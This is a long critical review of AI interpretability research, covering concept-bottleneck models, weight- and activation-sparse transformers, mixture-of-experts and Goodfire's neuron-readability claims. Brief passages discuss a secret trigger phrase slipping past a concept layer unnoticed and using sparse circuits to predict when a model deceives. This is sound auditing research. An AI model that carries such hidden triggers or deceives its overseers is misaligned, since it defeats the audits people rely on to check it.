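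The company used the small models to predict that Steerling's loss would be 2.61. The actual loss was 2.72, which is fairly close for such a large jump in scale. This suggests that developers can plan the training of a concept model in advance, but it doesn't show how an ordinary model would have done with the same data.

For that, Guide Labs offers a comparison with other small models. Its table averages seven benchmarks, two of which test mathematics. The last column below leaves those two out:

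| Model | Training compute, if Steerling's is 1 | All seven tests | Without mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA2 7B | About 2 | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | About 2 | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | About 2 | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | About 4 | 67.3 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | About 5 | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | About 16 | 60.0 | 71.1 |

Steerling beats two of the other models overall, but none when mathematics is excluded. Its maths scores depend heavily on the training data. On one of the two maths tests, additional training on a mixture with more mathematics and code raised its score from 14.0 to 44.4. LLaDA, the most similar model because it also fills in blanks, scores ten points higher with about twice the compute. Differences in data and training could explain much of any gap in this table, so it can't isolate the concept layer's effect on scores.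 It does show that a model with such a layer can be about as capable as ordinary small models from a few years earlier.

### Whether interpretability improves with scale

Guide Labs also claims that its models become easier to understand as they grow, based on four measures. The share of the output that goes through concepts rises, the tokens each concept promotes match its name better, the known and discovered concepts overlap less, and the concept loss falls. In earlier experiments, Ismail and colleagues found that concept detection accuracy stayed flat across three model sizes.

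Steerling's concept loss of 0.002 needs to be compared with a null baseline, because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. In one of the company's tests, passages had about eight labels each. If the loss is an average over all concepts, as its size implies, a useless model that gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would also score about 0.002. The February announcement has better evidence that Steerling detects concepts, an AUC of 96.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

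All four measures show whether the concept layer is working as its designers intended, but not whether people understand the model better. A larger model could route more of its output through well-named topics while the layers below became harder to follow. To support the broader claim, Guide Labs could show people explanations from a small and a large model and ask them to predict how each model would respond to a changed prompt.

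### What outsiders can check

All the measurements above come from Guide Labs, but outsiders can repeat some of them. Anyone with a graphics card that has about 18 GB of free memory can use the company's software package, *Steerling*, to run the model, see what the known concepts contribute and change their activations. With the package and the company's published list of concepts, an independent team could measure the named concepts' share of the output and try removing them. The team couldn't use the package to repeat the scaling experiments, because it leaves out the training code, or to search the training data for similar text.

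The evidence supports the claim that, for the released version of Steerling-8B, anyone with the software can calculate how much each concept added to any token's score. That is more than ordinary language models offer, and it could help a developer notice that an answer about medicine relied on concepts from advertising. An auditor looking for hidden behaviour would need much more. A secret trigger phrase has no label in Atlas, so its effect would probably pass through the discovered concepts or the remainder, and the phrase would be recognised in the layers below the concept layer.

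### Whether the accuracy trade-off is an artefact

Guide Labs accepts a small loss of performance. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Pietro Barbiero and colleagues go further and call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "an artefact of model design". They imagine a user with a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited time, and derive three conditions that a model must meet for that user.

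The alignment condition requires the model's concepts to change in the same direction as the user's. If the user thinks an apple has become larger, the model's score for "size" must rise, though it doesn't matter by how much.

The dependence condition requires that the output change only when a concept score changes. Barbiero and colleagues measure violations by comparing the directions in which the output and the concepts change. Suppose the only concept is *x*₁ and the output is 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂. The output rises fastest in the direction (3, 4), and the concept in the direction (1, 0). The cosine of the angle between these directions is 3/5, so the violation is 1 − (3/5)² = 0.64. Without the 4*x*₂ term, the violation would be 0.

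The model must also combine concepts in a way the user can follow. For a user who can follow only straight-line relationships, a suitable function *f* of a concept *c* satisfies

*f*(*c*) = ½ [*f*(*c* + δ) + *f*(*c* − δ)]

for every step δ. The function *f*(*c*) = *c* passes. For *f*(*c*) = *c*², the right-hand side is *c*² + δ², so it fails.

Developers can penalize violations in the training loss, which encourages the model to meet the conditions but doesn't guarantee it. They can also design the model so that it must meet them. For the dependence condition, this means a strict concept bottleneck with no side channel.

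Such a model has to give the same answer to any two inputs with identical concept scores, so if the correct answers differ, it gets at least one wrong. No design can remove this part of the trade-off as long as the concept scores leave out something the task requires.

Adding concepts would help, but people have to define and keep track of them. The scores could also carry extra information. As written, the alignment condition allows this, because it restricts only changes that the user sees as an increase. A bird model whose "black wings" score also reveals the species could therefore meet all three conditions, as long as birds without black wings scored lower.

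Barbiero and colleagues instead pair the interpretable model with a residual model, which resembles Steerling's remainder. They want to shield the interpretable part from the residual and to preserve interpretable properties in the residual. These safeguards are sensible, but users still need to know how much of an answer comes from the residual.

Barbiero and colleagues report that language models built on their theory match equivalent opaque ones with no loss of interpretability. This supports their claim for the models they compared. Guide Labs' experiment without a residual suggests the opposite, since forcing everything through concepts made that model much worse at predicting text. The results may differ because of what passes through the residual. Training matched pairs of models at several sizes would help to settle the question, if researchers published the difference in prediction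 loss and the residual's share of the output for each pair.

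## Judging language models made sparse so that their circuits can be read

Steerling's concept layer makes the last step of a language model readable but leaves the layers below it as hard to interpret as before. Some researchers instead try to simplify the whole network, without naming any concepts in advance. Their models have so few connections, or so few active parts, that people can hope to trace an output back through the network and work out what each part does.

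### Forcing most of the weights to zero

In an ordinary language model, nearly every weight is nonzero, and a neuron typically connects to thousands of others. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, to continue Python code. In these models, as few as one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

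After each adjustment of the weights, the training program keeps the largest weights in every table, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if it can keep two of the weights 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it keeps 0.9 and −0.7. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later adjustment makes it large enough. The program starts with all the weights in use and gradually reduces the number it keeps, usually over the first half of training.

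Even a model like this has too many connections to read at once. The researchers therefore wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a line of code, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. Their pruning program gives every node (a neuron, or a channel that carries one number between layers) an on-off switch, and sets the switches to minimise

task loss + λ × number of nodes left on

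A node that is switched off is held at its average value over the training text. The researchers usually looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer (e^−0.15 ≈ 0.86). When they instead switched off the circuit and left everything else on, the model did very badly at the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

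### Closing a quotation mark

In Python, a piece of text can open with a single or a double quotation mark, but it has to close with the same kind. The circuit for choosing the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

Near the start of the network, one neuron is positive at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. Later in the network is an attention head, a part that copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. The first neuron determines which token the head copies from, and the second determines what it copies.

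Suppose the opening mark is double and gets an attention score of 4, while four other tokens get 0. The head converts these scores into shares, giving the mark e⁴ / (e⁴ + 4), or 93%. If the second neuron's signal is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for ordinary tokens, the head copies +0.93, which raises the score of a closing double mark. For a single mark it would copy −0.93.

Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each circuit they interpreted by hand. The main components of the circuit for closing quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. Some of its nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text, but others don't. The account therefore explains how the model closes quotation marks, but not everything these components do.

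A circuit for closing lists passed a harder test. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages these detections over all the tokens so far, and treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. If the threshold were 0.15, two opening brackets among 10 tokens would average 0.2, and the circuit would correctly treat the list as nested. Among 40 tokens they would average only 0.05, so the model should wrongly close a long nested list with one bracket.

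The unpruned model did make this mistake. It also closed a simple list with two brackets when an earlier comment contained unmatched opening brackets. The researchers had predicted both errors from the circuit, which is much better evidence than a plausible diagram. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so they may use a similar method.

### How much smaller the circuits are

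When a sparse and a dense model had about the same loss on ordinary code, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. The main measure of size was the number of connections, which favours sparse models almost automatically. Ten neurons that feed ten others have 100 connections in a dense model, but only about ten when 90% of the weights are zero, even though the neurons are the same.

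*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found this effect in an image model that had lost up to 90% of its weights after training. Its circuits contained up to nine times fewer weights, but not a smaller share of the remaining weights, and they tended to involve slightly more of the model's nodes. Removing weights from a finished model may therefore not be enough, whereas OpenAI's models could still change as the limit tightened.

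In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Jacob Drori (2026) repeated the OpenAI experiment on simple English stories, measuring circuit size in nodes rather than connections. Sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only some did, and by a smaller margin.

### Whether the model really uses these circuits

Drori then gave the pruning program a nonsense task, which was to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. There was no reason to expect the model to have a circuit for this, but the program found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes.

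Deleting parts can create behaviour that the full model doesn't have. Suppose one part adds 5 to the score of "is" and another subtracts 5. The two cancel out in the full model, but a program that can delete only the second part can raise the word's score by 5. A commenter on Drori's post suggests deleting random or deliberately awkward selections of the supposedly irrelevant parts, so that the program can't choose a convenient combination.

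Some circuits also gave wrong answers where the full model was right. In a sentence such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", the next word should be "her". If every example has one man and one woman, a circuit can find the right word by using either the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. With two women's names, the second rule wrongly gives "him". When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the right word an average probability of 81%, but many of the pruned circuits gave it a probability of almost zero.

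Drori set deleted nodes to zero because this made the circuits smaller, but suspects that OpenAI's method of setting them to their average values is more faithful. Drori's results may therefore exaggerate the problem in the original work. Still, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits also fall short of a stricter test, in which an irrelevant node can take any of its normal values rather than just its average. Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself.

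Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided pruning in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* by testing one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, and a language model wrote a rule for when this changed the predictions, such as "after a verb of speaking". They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25%. A rule also could not apply to more than half of the text, since one that applied everywhere would pass without explaining anything.

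The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a rule that passed on text the language model hadn't seen:

| Model | Passed on one new sample of text | Passed reliably across ten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, dense, 70 million weights | 5.0% | 0.4% |

This is the best evidence that sparse training itself makes models more readable. But 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model still had no reliable rule, and even a reliable rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

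### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as an equally capable dense one. Leo Gao calls this "a terrible cost" in a forum post, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*.

This is partly because the chips that run language models are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the units built for blocks, but only about 60 trillion in its other units. When the nonzero weights are scattered, the chip must either multiply mostly zeros or use its slower units. The training program also calculates adjustments for the weights at zero, in case some of them should become nonzero again. The researchers expect better software to help, but think sparse models cannot match dense ones in efficiency.

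Other kinds of sparsity can save compute. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, wrote code that lets chips exploit scattered zeros in the layers that contain a model's neurons. They report that those layers can be more than 99% sparse with almost no loss of performance. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) found that when training text is limited, sparse models can match dense ones with about an eighth to a tenth of the arithmetic. Neither paper is about interpretability, and the sparsity that saves the most compute may not make circuits readable.

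OpenAI's researchers found that making a network wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed lowered its loss and shrank its circuits. Allowing more nonzero weights also lowered the loss but made the circuits larger, and training on more text generally had the same effect. The researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas even the smallest Llama 3.1 model has eight billion weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes both this limit and the cost of training as problems.

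### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

Developers are unlikely to accept such drawbacks in their main models, so Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two to correspond step by step, with "bridges" that translate activations between them in both directions. Training rewards accurate translation. It also runs mixed models that begin in one network and finish in the other, and penalises predictions that differ from the dense model's.

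To test the bridges, the researchers gave the models text that began with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type as if the mark were single, then used the bridges to translate that change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

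These results suggest that some parts of the sparse model correspond to something the dense model uses, but they don't show that the dense model reaches its answers by the same steps. A bridged sparse model is a post-hoc explanation of the dense one, so it needs the same tests of faithfulness as any other such explanation.

Even deciding whether two models share a circuit can be difficult. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with about 416 million weights to choose the next step in short logical proofs. They compared a dense version with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The ten highest-ranked attention heads in each circuit were largely the same when the software settled tied scores by a fixed rule, but the overlap fell sharply when the researchers settled the ties at random. The circuits' connections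 overlapped little either way, and sometimes the overlap was close to chance.

### Limiting which neurons are active

Developers can also leave the connections alone and limit how many neurons are active at once. In an early attempt at Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the function that a layer applies to its neurons' totals:

SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*)

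Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, with most going to the largest. Multiplying each total by its share turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) into (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A concept spread thinly over many neurons therefore produces a weak signal, which makes the network more likely to represent it with a single neuron.

This change alone made models perform like ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a step that rescales each layer's activations to a standard overall size recovered the lost performance. People then spent a minute or two on each neuron, without knowing which kind of model it came from, looking for a single idea that explained its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, they found one for about 60% of neurons, compared with 35% in ordinary models.

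But the rescaling step also enlarges the weak, spread-out signals that SoLU has shrunk. One neuron seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially when they described parts of the body. After rescaling, many more of its weak activations came from unrelated text. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the model was probably still using superposition, now hidden in small activations where people were less likely to look. Someone who read only the clear neurons could wrongly believe they had understood the whole layer.

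The benefit also shrank in the largest model, which had 50 billion weights. There, 42% of neurons were readable, compared with 33% in the ordinary version. With 60 neurons tested from each, that is a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers later became more pessimistic about this measure, because a neuron can have one meaning when it is strongly active and several others when it is weakly active.

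Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, set a hard limit instead. In each layer of their small model, only the eight most active of 8,192 neurons can pass anything on. An AI model wrote descriptions of the neurons and used them to predict when each would be active. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. A control with random weights would have made this result more convincing, since Heap and colleagues found that such scores can be high even for random networks.

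The model predicts "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". Eleven neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of the probability it gave "eat". Without those neurons, the model still gave the word a fifth of its original probability, so other parts must contribute too. The circuits also leave out the attention heads.

This kind of sparsity seems much cheaper. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models and found that the loss approximately followed

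loss = 1.696 × *M*^−0.038 × *K*^−0.015

where *M* is the relative width of the layers and *K* the number of active neurons. Reducing *K* from 64 to 8 without raising the loss takes layers about 2.3 times as wide, since 8^(0.015/0.038) ≈ 2.3. All 35 models were tiny and learned only from simple children's stories, so the formula may not hold for a chatbot.

### Routing text to specialised experts

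Many large language models already leave most of their parts unused when processing a given token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Developers use this design to save compute, but it might also make models easier to read.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested how well single neurons could detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech. Neurons inside experts detected them better than neurons in dense models, especially when the router chose a smaller share of the experts. But the comparison favours experts. The researchers used the best result from any expert in any layer, which gave the models with experts many more chances. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router sent to it.

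They also had an AI model describe whole experts. One closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting documents, and another responds to the names of Iranian provinces and districts. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 out of 1 when a second AI model used them to recognise new examples. An AI model then wrote sentences to fit the descriptions of 30 experts, and the researchers checked the sentences by hand. The matching expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. The researchers didn't remove the expert to see whether the prediction changed. Herbst and colleagues recommend such ablations and warn against relying on descriptions alone for safety.

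Knowing that an expert closes brackets doesn't explain how it does so, because each expert is a network of many neurons. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, tried to make the neurons readable too. Their router estimates from the experts' weights, without running them, which experts will have the fewest active neurons, and favours those. They report better text prediction than GPT-2 and more readable features than those from sparse autoencoders. But GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, so beating it doesn't show that the design could compete with current models.

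### What a claim about a larger model would need

OpenAI's announcement, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), describes models that work in "simpler, more traceable steps". That description is fair for small models on simple tasks. But the researchers wrote the tasks themselves, and the three circuits they interpreted by hand were ones that looked simple. For a claim about a larger model, someone other than the developer should choose the tasks in advance, and the developer should report how many circuits nobody could understand. The pruning program should also fail to find small circuits for nonsense tasks.

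The developer should also compare the model with a dense one trained with the same compute, not just one with the same loss.

Pruning starts from a known task, but auditors are looking for behaviour that nobody has described, so they would have to start from the connections and work out what these do. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that this would have worked for the quotation marks, but think it would have been difficult for the brackets. At a day per circuit and 250 working days a year, one person would also need 40 years to get through 10,000 circuits, and the circuits for complicated behaviour would be much larger.

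The researchers also propose the more modest step of training a bridged sparse model on only one important kind of behaviour, such as deception or the refusal of requests. This would need less compute and could support a claim about that behaviour in the dense model. To test a claim about deception, they could use the sparse circuit to predict when the dense model will deceive someone, then check the predictions in situations unlike those used to train the sparse model.

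## Judging the claim that ordinary networks are already readable

OpenAI built its sparse models because ordinary networks seemed too tangled to study directly. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that ordinary networks aren't too tangled. If he is right, people can read them neuron by neuron without first rebuilding them or training a sparse autoencoder.

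Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. His change of mind attracted attention because he had helped establish the opposite view by co-writing *Zoom In*, the 2020 article that made polysemantic neurons famous. He presents his essay as a working hypothesis, but *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, mentions a researcher who called it a major moment in scientific history.

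### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image network from 2014. It responds strongly to cat faces and the fronts of cars, which seem to have nothing in common.

Researchers had studied the neuron partly through feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts an image to maximise the neuron's activation. In *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, the Chinese technology reporter 高 (2026) writes that Cammarata thinks this went wrong because the network's training photographs include so many cats and dogs that the program tended to add whiskers and fur, whether or not these helped activate the neuron. Cammarata's team made the program stay close to the activations that real photographs produce, and also looked for the images that suppress the neuron most.

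Pointed fox faces, flames and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat activated the neuron, while round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it. Cammarata concludes that it detects a V shape, which cat faces and car fronts share.

The images that suppress the neuron are the strongest part of this evidence, since a neuron for cars has no obvious reason to be suppressed by wheels. But the team arrived at the label "V shape" by looking at the same images the label is used to explain. A stricter test would be to write down the expected activations first, then show the network plain drawings of Vs and circles.

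*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car detector passed its signal to a group of dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah took this as a sign that the network was storing "car" in spare capacity, to be recovered later. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses the combination that would recover it. According to 高, Cammarata's team traced and ablated the circuit and decided that the "dog" neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. These neurons then send their signal to both the car and the dog classifiers. Cammarata also says that he never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example. It is fair to criticize the field for building so much on one case, but one withdrawn example doesn't show that no others exist.

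### Neurons that grow like branches

Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" instead. In this theory, a neuron starts by detecting one thing, then extends to related things, and from those to others. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find the combination arbitrary.

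The theory needs a safeguard, because a chain of associations can connect almost anything. In an example that 高 relays, a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers spreads to yellow things in general, to round things, to dogs in flower fields and eventually to broccoli. Cammarata answers that he follows neurons through training and sees them grow this way, so the order of the steps is observed. A control would make this more convincing. Researchers could splice the histories of two unrelated neurons and check whether judges who don't know which histories are real find the spliced ones less coherent.

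Cammarata's strongest result concerns InceptionV1's last layer, where the original researchers could interpret almost no neurons. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with design improvements that developers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones have a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones have separate neurons for particular kinds.

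This suggests that much of the mess came from the old design rather than from a shortage of neurons. It also makes the essay's title too broad. When Cammarata retrained the original design, its deep layers still came out messy, though he found that even their least legible neurons responded to related features. The claim is about networks with modern designs, which are the ones people now use.

To see how a network responds to a real shortage of neurons, Cammarata cut an early layer that detects curves from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. He reports that each of the ten neurons had a clear but broader job. One, for example, combined ten detectors for curves at different angles. If networks respond to a shortage by packing unrelated concepts together, each neuron should have responded to a mix of unrelated features.

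That experiment is less decisive than it looks. Superposition suits only concepts that seldom occur together, and nearly every photograph contains curves at many angles, so even a network that uses superposition elsewhere would be unlikely to use it for curves. Repeating the experiment on a layer that represents many rare concepts, such as the names of people or places, would be a better test.

### The estimate of 90%

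For language models, Cammarata's headline figure counts "poles" rather than neurons. The neurons described so far replace negative totals with zero, but those in most current language models can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Each computes two weighted sums of its inputs, *g* and *u*, and combines them:

activation = *u* × *g* / (1 + e^−*g*)

The sum *g* works as a gate. If *g* is 4, the activation is about 7.9 when *u* is 2 and about −7.9 when *u* is −2. If *g* is −4, the gate is nearly closed and the activation stays within 0.15 of zero for either value of *u*. A neuron can therefore have two poles, serving one function when its activation is strongly positive and another when it is strongly negative.

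In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles do mainly one thing, though many also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% do two connected things, and he does not yet understand 2–4%. If the 90% applied independently to both poles of a neuron, only about 81% of neurons would do mainly one thing at each pole (0.9 × 0.9). A network with a million neurons has two million poles, so 2–4% would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles that are not yet understood.

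These figures are much higher than those from 2023. That year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Anthropic researchers studied a one-layer model and scored its median neuron 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. But the models, the tools and the standard for what counts as interpretable have all changed since then, so we can't tell from the increase how much each contributed.

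Cammarata explains in a footnote that his percentage depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or three. He would rather call these responses related without counting them, and he included a number mainly because early readers felt lost without one. He also found that some of the neuron's seemingly unrelated activations came just before the word "boat". His tool had missed this because it looked only at earlier text.

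So the 90% figure is an expert's judgement with a flexible threshold. Even if it is roughly right, it is unsuitable for comparing models unless someone else can apply the same rule and get a similar result.

### What Goodfire measured in November

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026), replaced some of that judgement with experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. It set out three ways neurons could have proved unusable for interpretation. Single neurons might rarely do anything identifiable, each might respond to too many different things for a short description, or descriptions might be too vague to predict when a neuron is active.

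To test the first possibility, they kept only the strongest activations for each token and set the rest to zero. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts the router had chosen raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

To find out what the neurons do, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier parts of the network activate each one and which later parts use its output, then grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others, though the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

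AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each. The researchers checked the descriptions by asking an AI judge to use them:

| Task for the judge | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell passages that activate the neuron from random text | 95% correct |
| Predict the neuron's activation token by token, where it is strongly active | Repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron |
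| Write text that activates the neuron | Stronger activations than any in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

The second task is the most informative because it tests what the neuron does for the model. Researchers ablate a neuron and then put the predicted activations in its place. The 73% is a share of the most damage that could be repaired. Suppose ablation does 10 units of damage, of which at most 8 could be repaired. A score of 73% then means the predicted activations repair about 5.8 units, or 58% of the total damage.

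This is much better evidence than a list of plausible labels. It also applies to the conditions that suit neurons best, since Tigges and colleagues found that the stronger an activation is, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely they can describe it. They attribute most of a neuron's influence to activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

### The 2.9% in training compute

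A 2.9% rise in loss sounds negligible, but Bushnaq has pointed out that the same rise is much worse for a model whose loss is already low. Expressing it as lost training compute takes three assumptions: the model's loss *L*, the floor that no amount of training can get below, and the exponent of the scaling curve. The thinned-out model then performs like one trained with this share of the original compute:

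share = (1 + 0.029 × *L* / (*L* − floor))^(−1/exponent)

For example, if *L* is 2.0, the loss rises to 2.058. Further training could lower the original loss of 2.0 by at most 0.3 if the floor is 1.7, as in the earlier example of a scaling curve, or by at most 0.1 if the floor is 1.9.

| Loss above the floor | Exponent 0.15 | Exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 31% of the compute | 55% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 22% |

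These inputs are guesses, and the range is too wide to quote any one cell as the answer. But even in the most favourable cell, removing the activations was equivalent to losing nearly half of the training compute, so "2.9%" should not be read as "almost nothing was lost".

The result still compares well with sparse autoencoders. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one at a single layer usually leaves a model performing as if it had less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of its compute. Three of the four cells above are better than a tenth, even though Goodfire removed activations throughout the network. However, an autoencoder replaces the activations, whereas Goodfire left the surviving ones unchanged and did not use the descriptions, so the 2.9% measures only how few neurons the model needs at once.

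### Why random text is an easy contrast

The judge's 95% accuracy depends on which passages it had to tell apart. Few random passages are about ships, so a description as loose as "disasters at sea" would score well for the *Titanic* neuron. It would fail if the other passages were about the *Lusitania*, and that comparison tests whether the description is specific to the *Titanic*. Harder contrasts would include passages on the same subject that leave the neuron inactive, and passages that activate its closest neighbours.

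The problem is worse for neurons that are rarely active. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time about both active and inactive passages. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 active ones but also flag 4,995 inactive ones, so only about 2% of the flagged passages would be active. An auditor who used such descriptions to search a large collection of conversations would spend nearly all their time on passages flagged by mistake.

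The other comparison to make is with a random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. To avoid similar false findings about AI models, the paper recommends testing each finding against an explicit alternative. For Goodfire's descriptions, the obvious alternative is that the neuron responds only to a particular word. Running the same agents and judge on a randomised copy of the model would show how much of the result this alternative could explain.

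### The same test on 23 models

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous team inneratom-ai (2026), repeats the measurement on 23 open models ranging from 270 million to 35 billion weights. It fixes the permitted rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measures how many neurons each model has to keep for each token.

In all four families of dense models, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed went up:

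| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Whether large models are "cleaner" therefore depends on whether one counts the share of neurons or their number. The share matters for a theory of how networks organise themselves, but a person who wants to read the computation has to deal with the number. At one second per neuron, reading 286,000 neurons would take more than three days for a single token.

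The comparison probably favors the large models. Their losses are closer to the floor, so by the formula above, a 2.9% rise in loss is equivalent to removing more training compute from them than from small models. If the permitted damage were set in compute instead, the number of neurons would rise even more steeply.

But answering a particular question doesn't require reading every neuron. The model needs those neurons to predict text almost as well as before, while a question about one prediction may involve only a few of them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and had used neurons to trace circuits. If such circuits stay small, the totals in the table matter less. An auditor who doesn't know which prediction to ask about still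 faces those totals.

inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's choice of model and counting rule flattered the result. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Goodfire left it untouched. Goodfire kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%. With the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all of them together is more efficient, and brings the share needed down to 12%. That is still sparser than any Gemma 3 model, so the correction weakens Goodfire's finding without overturning it.

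Expert neurons in general may also seem more selective than they are, because they look unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, the team grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering program instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the text in advance. The team has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on which token is being handled, so the result could be different.

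### What a neuron adds to the output

Most descriptions of neurons are based on the text that activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what each neuron adds to the hidden state, the list of numbers that a language model passes from layer to layer. Each neuron adds one fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation. The two researchers did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, so it is a useful check on a claim that mostly comes from one company.

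One example is a neuron in the smallest Llama 3.1 model that is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds "John" in both cases, although it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs alone. An automated description based on when the neuron is active doesn't mention the name.

In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When neurons' outputs were moved to other layers, they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network, which answers a common worry that each layer has its own code. However, the 1% figure depends on the tool used to interpret the outputs, and the count might miss contributions that the tool can't put into words.

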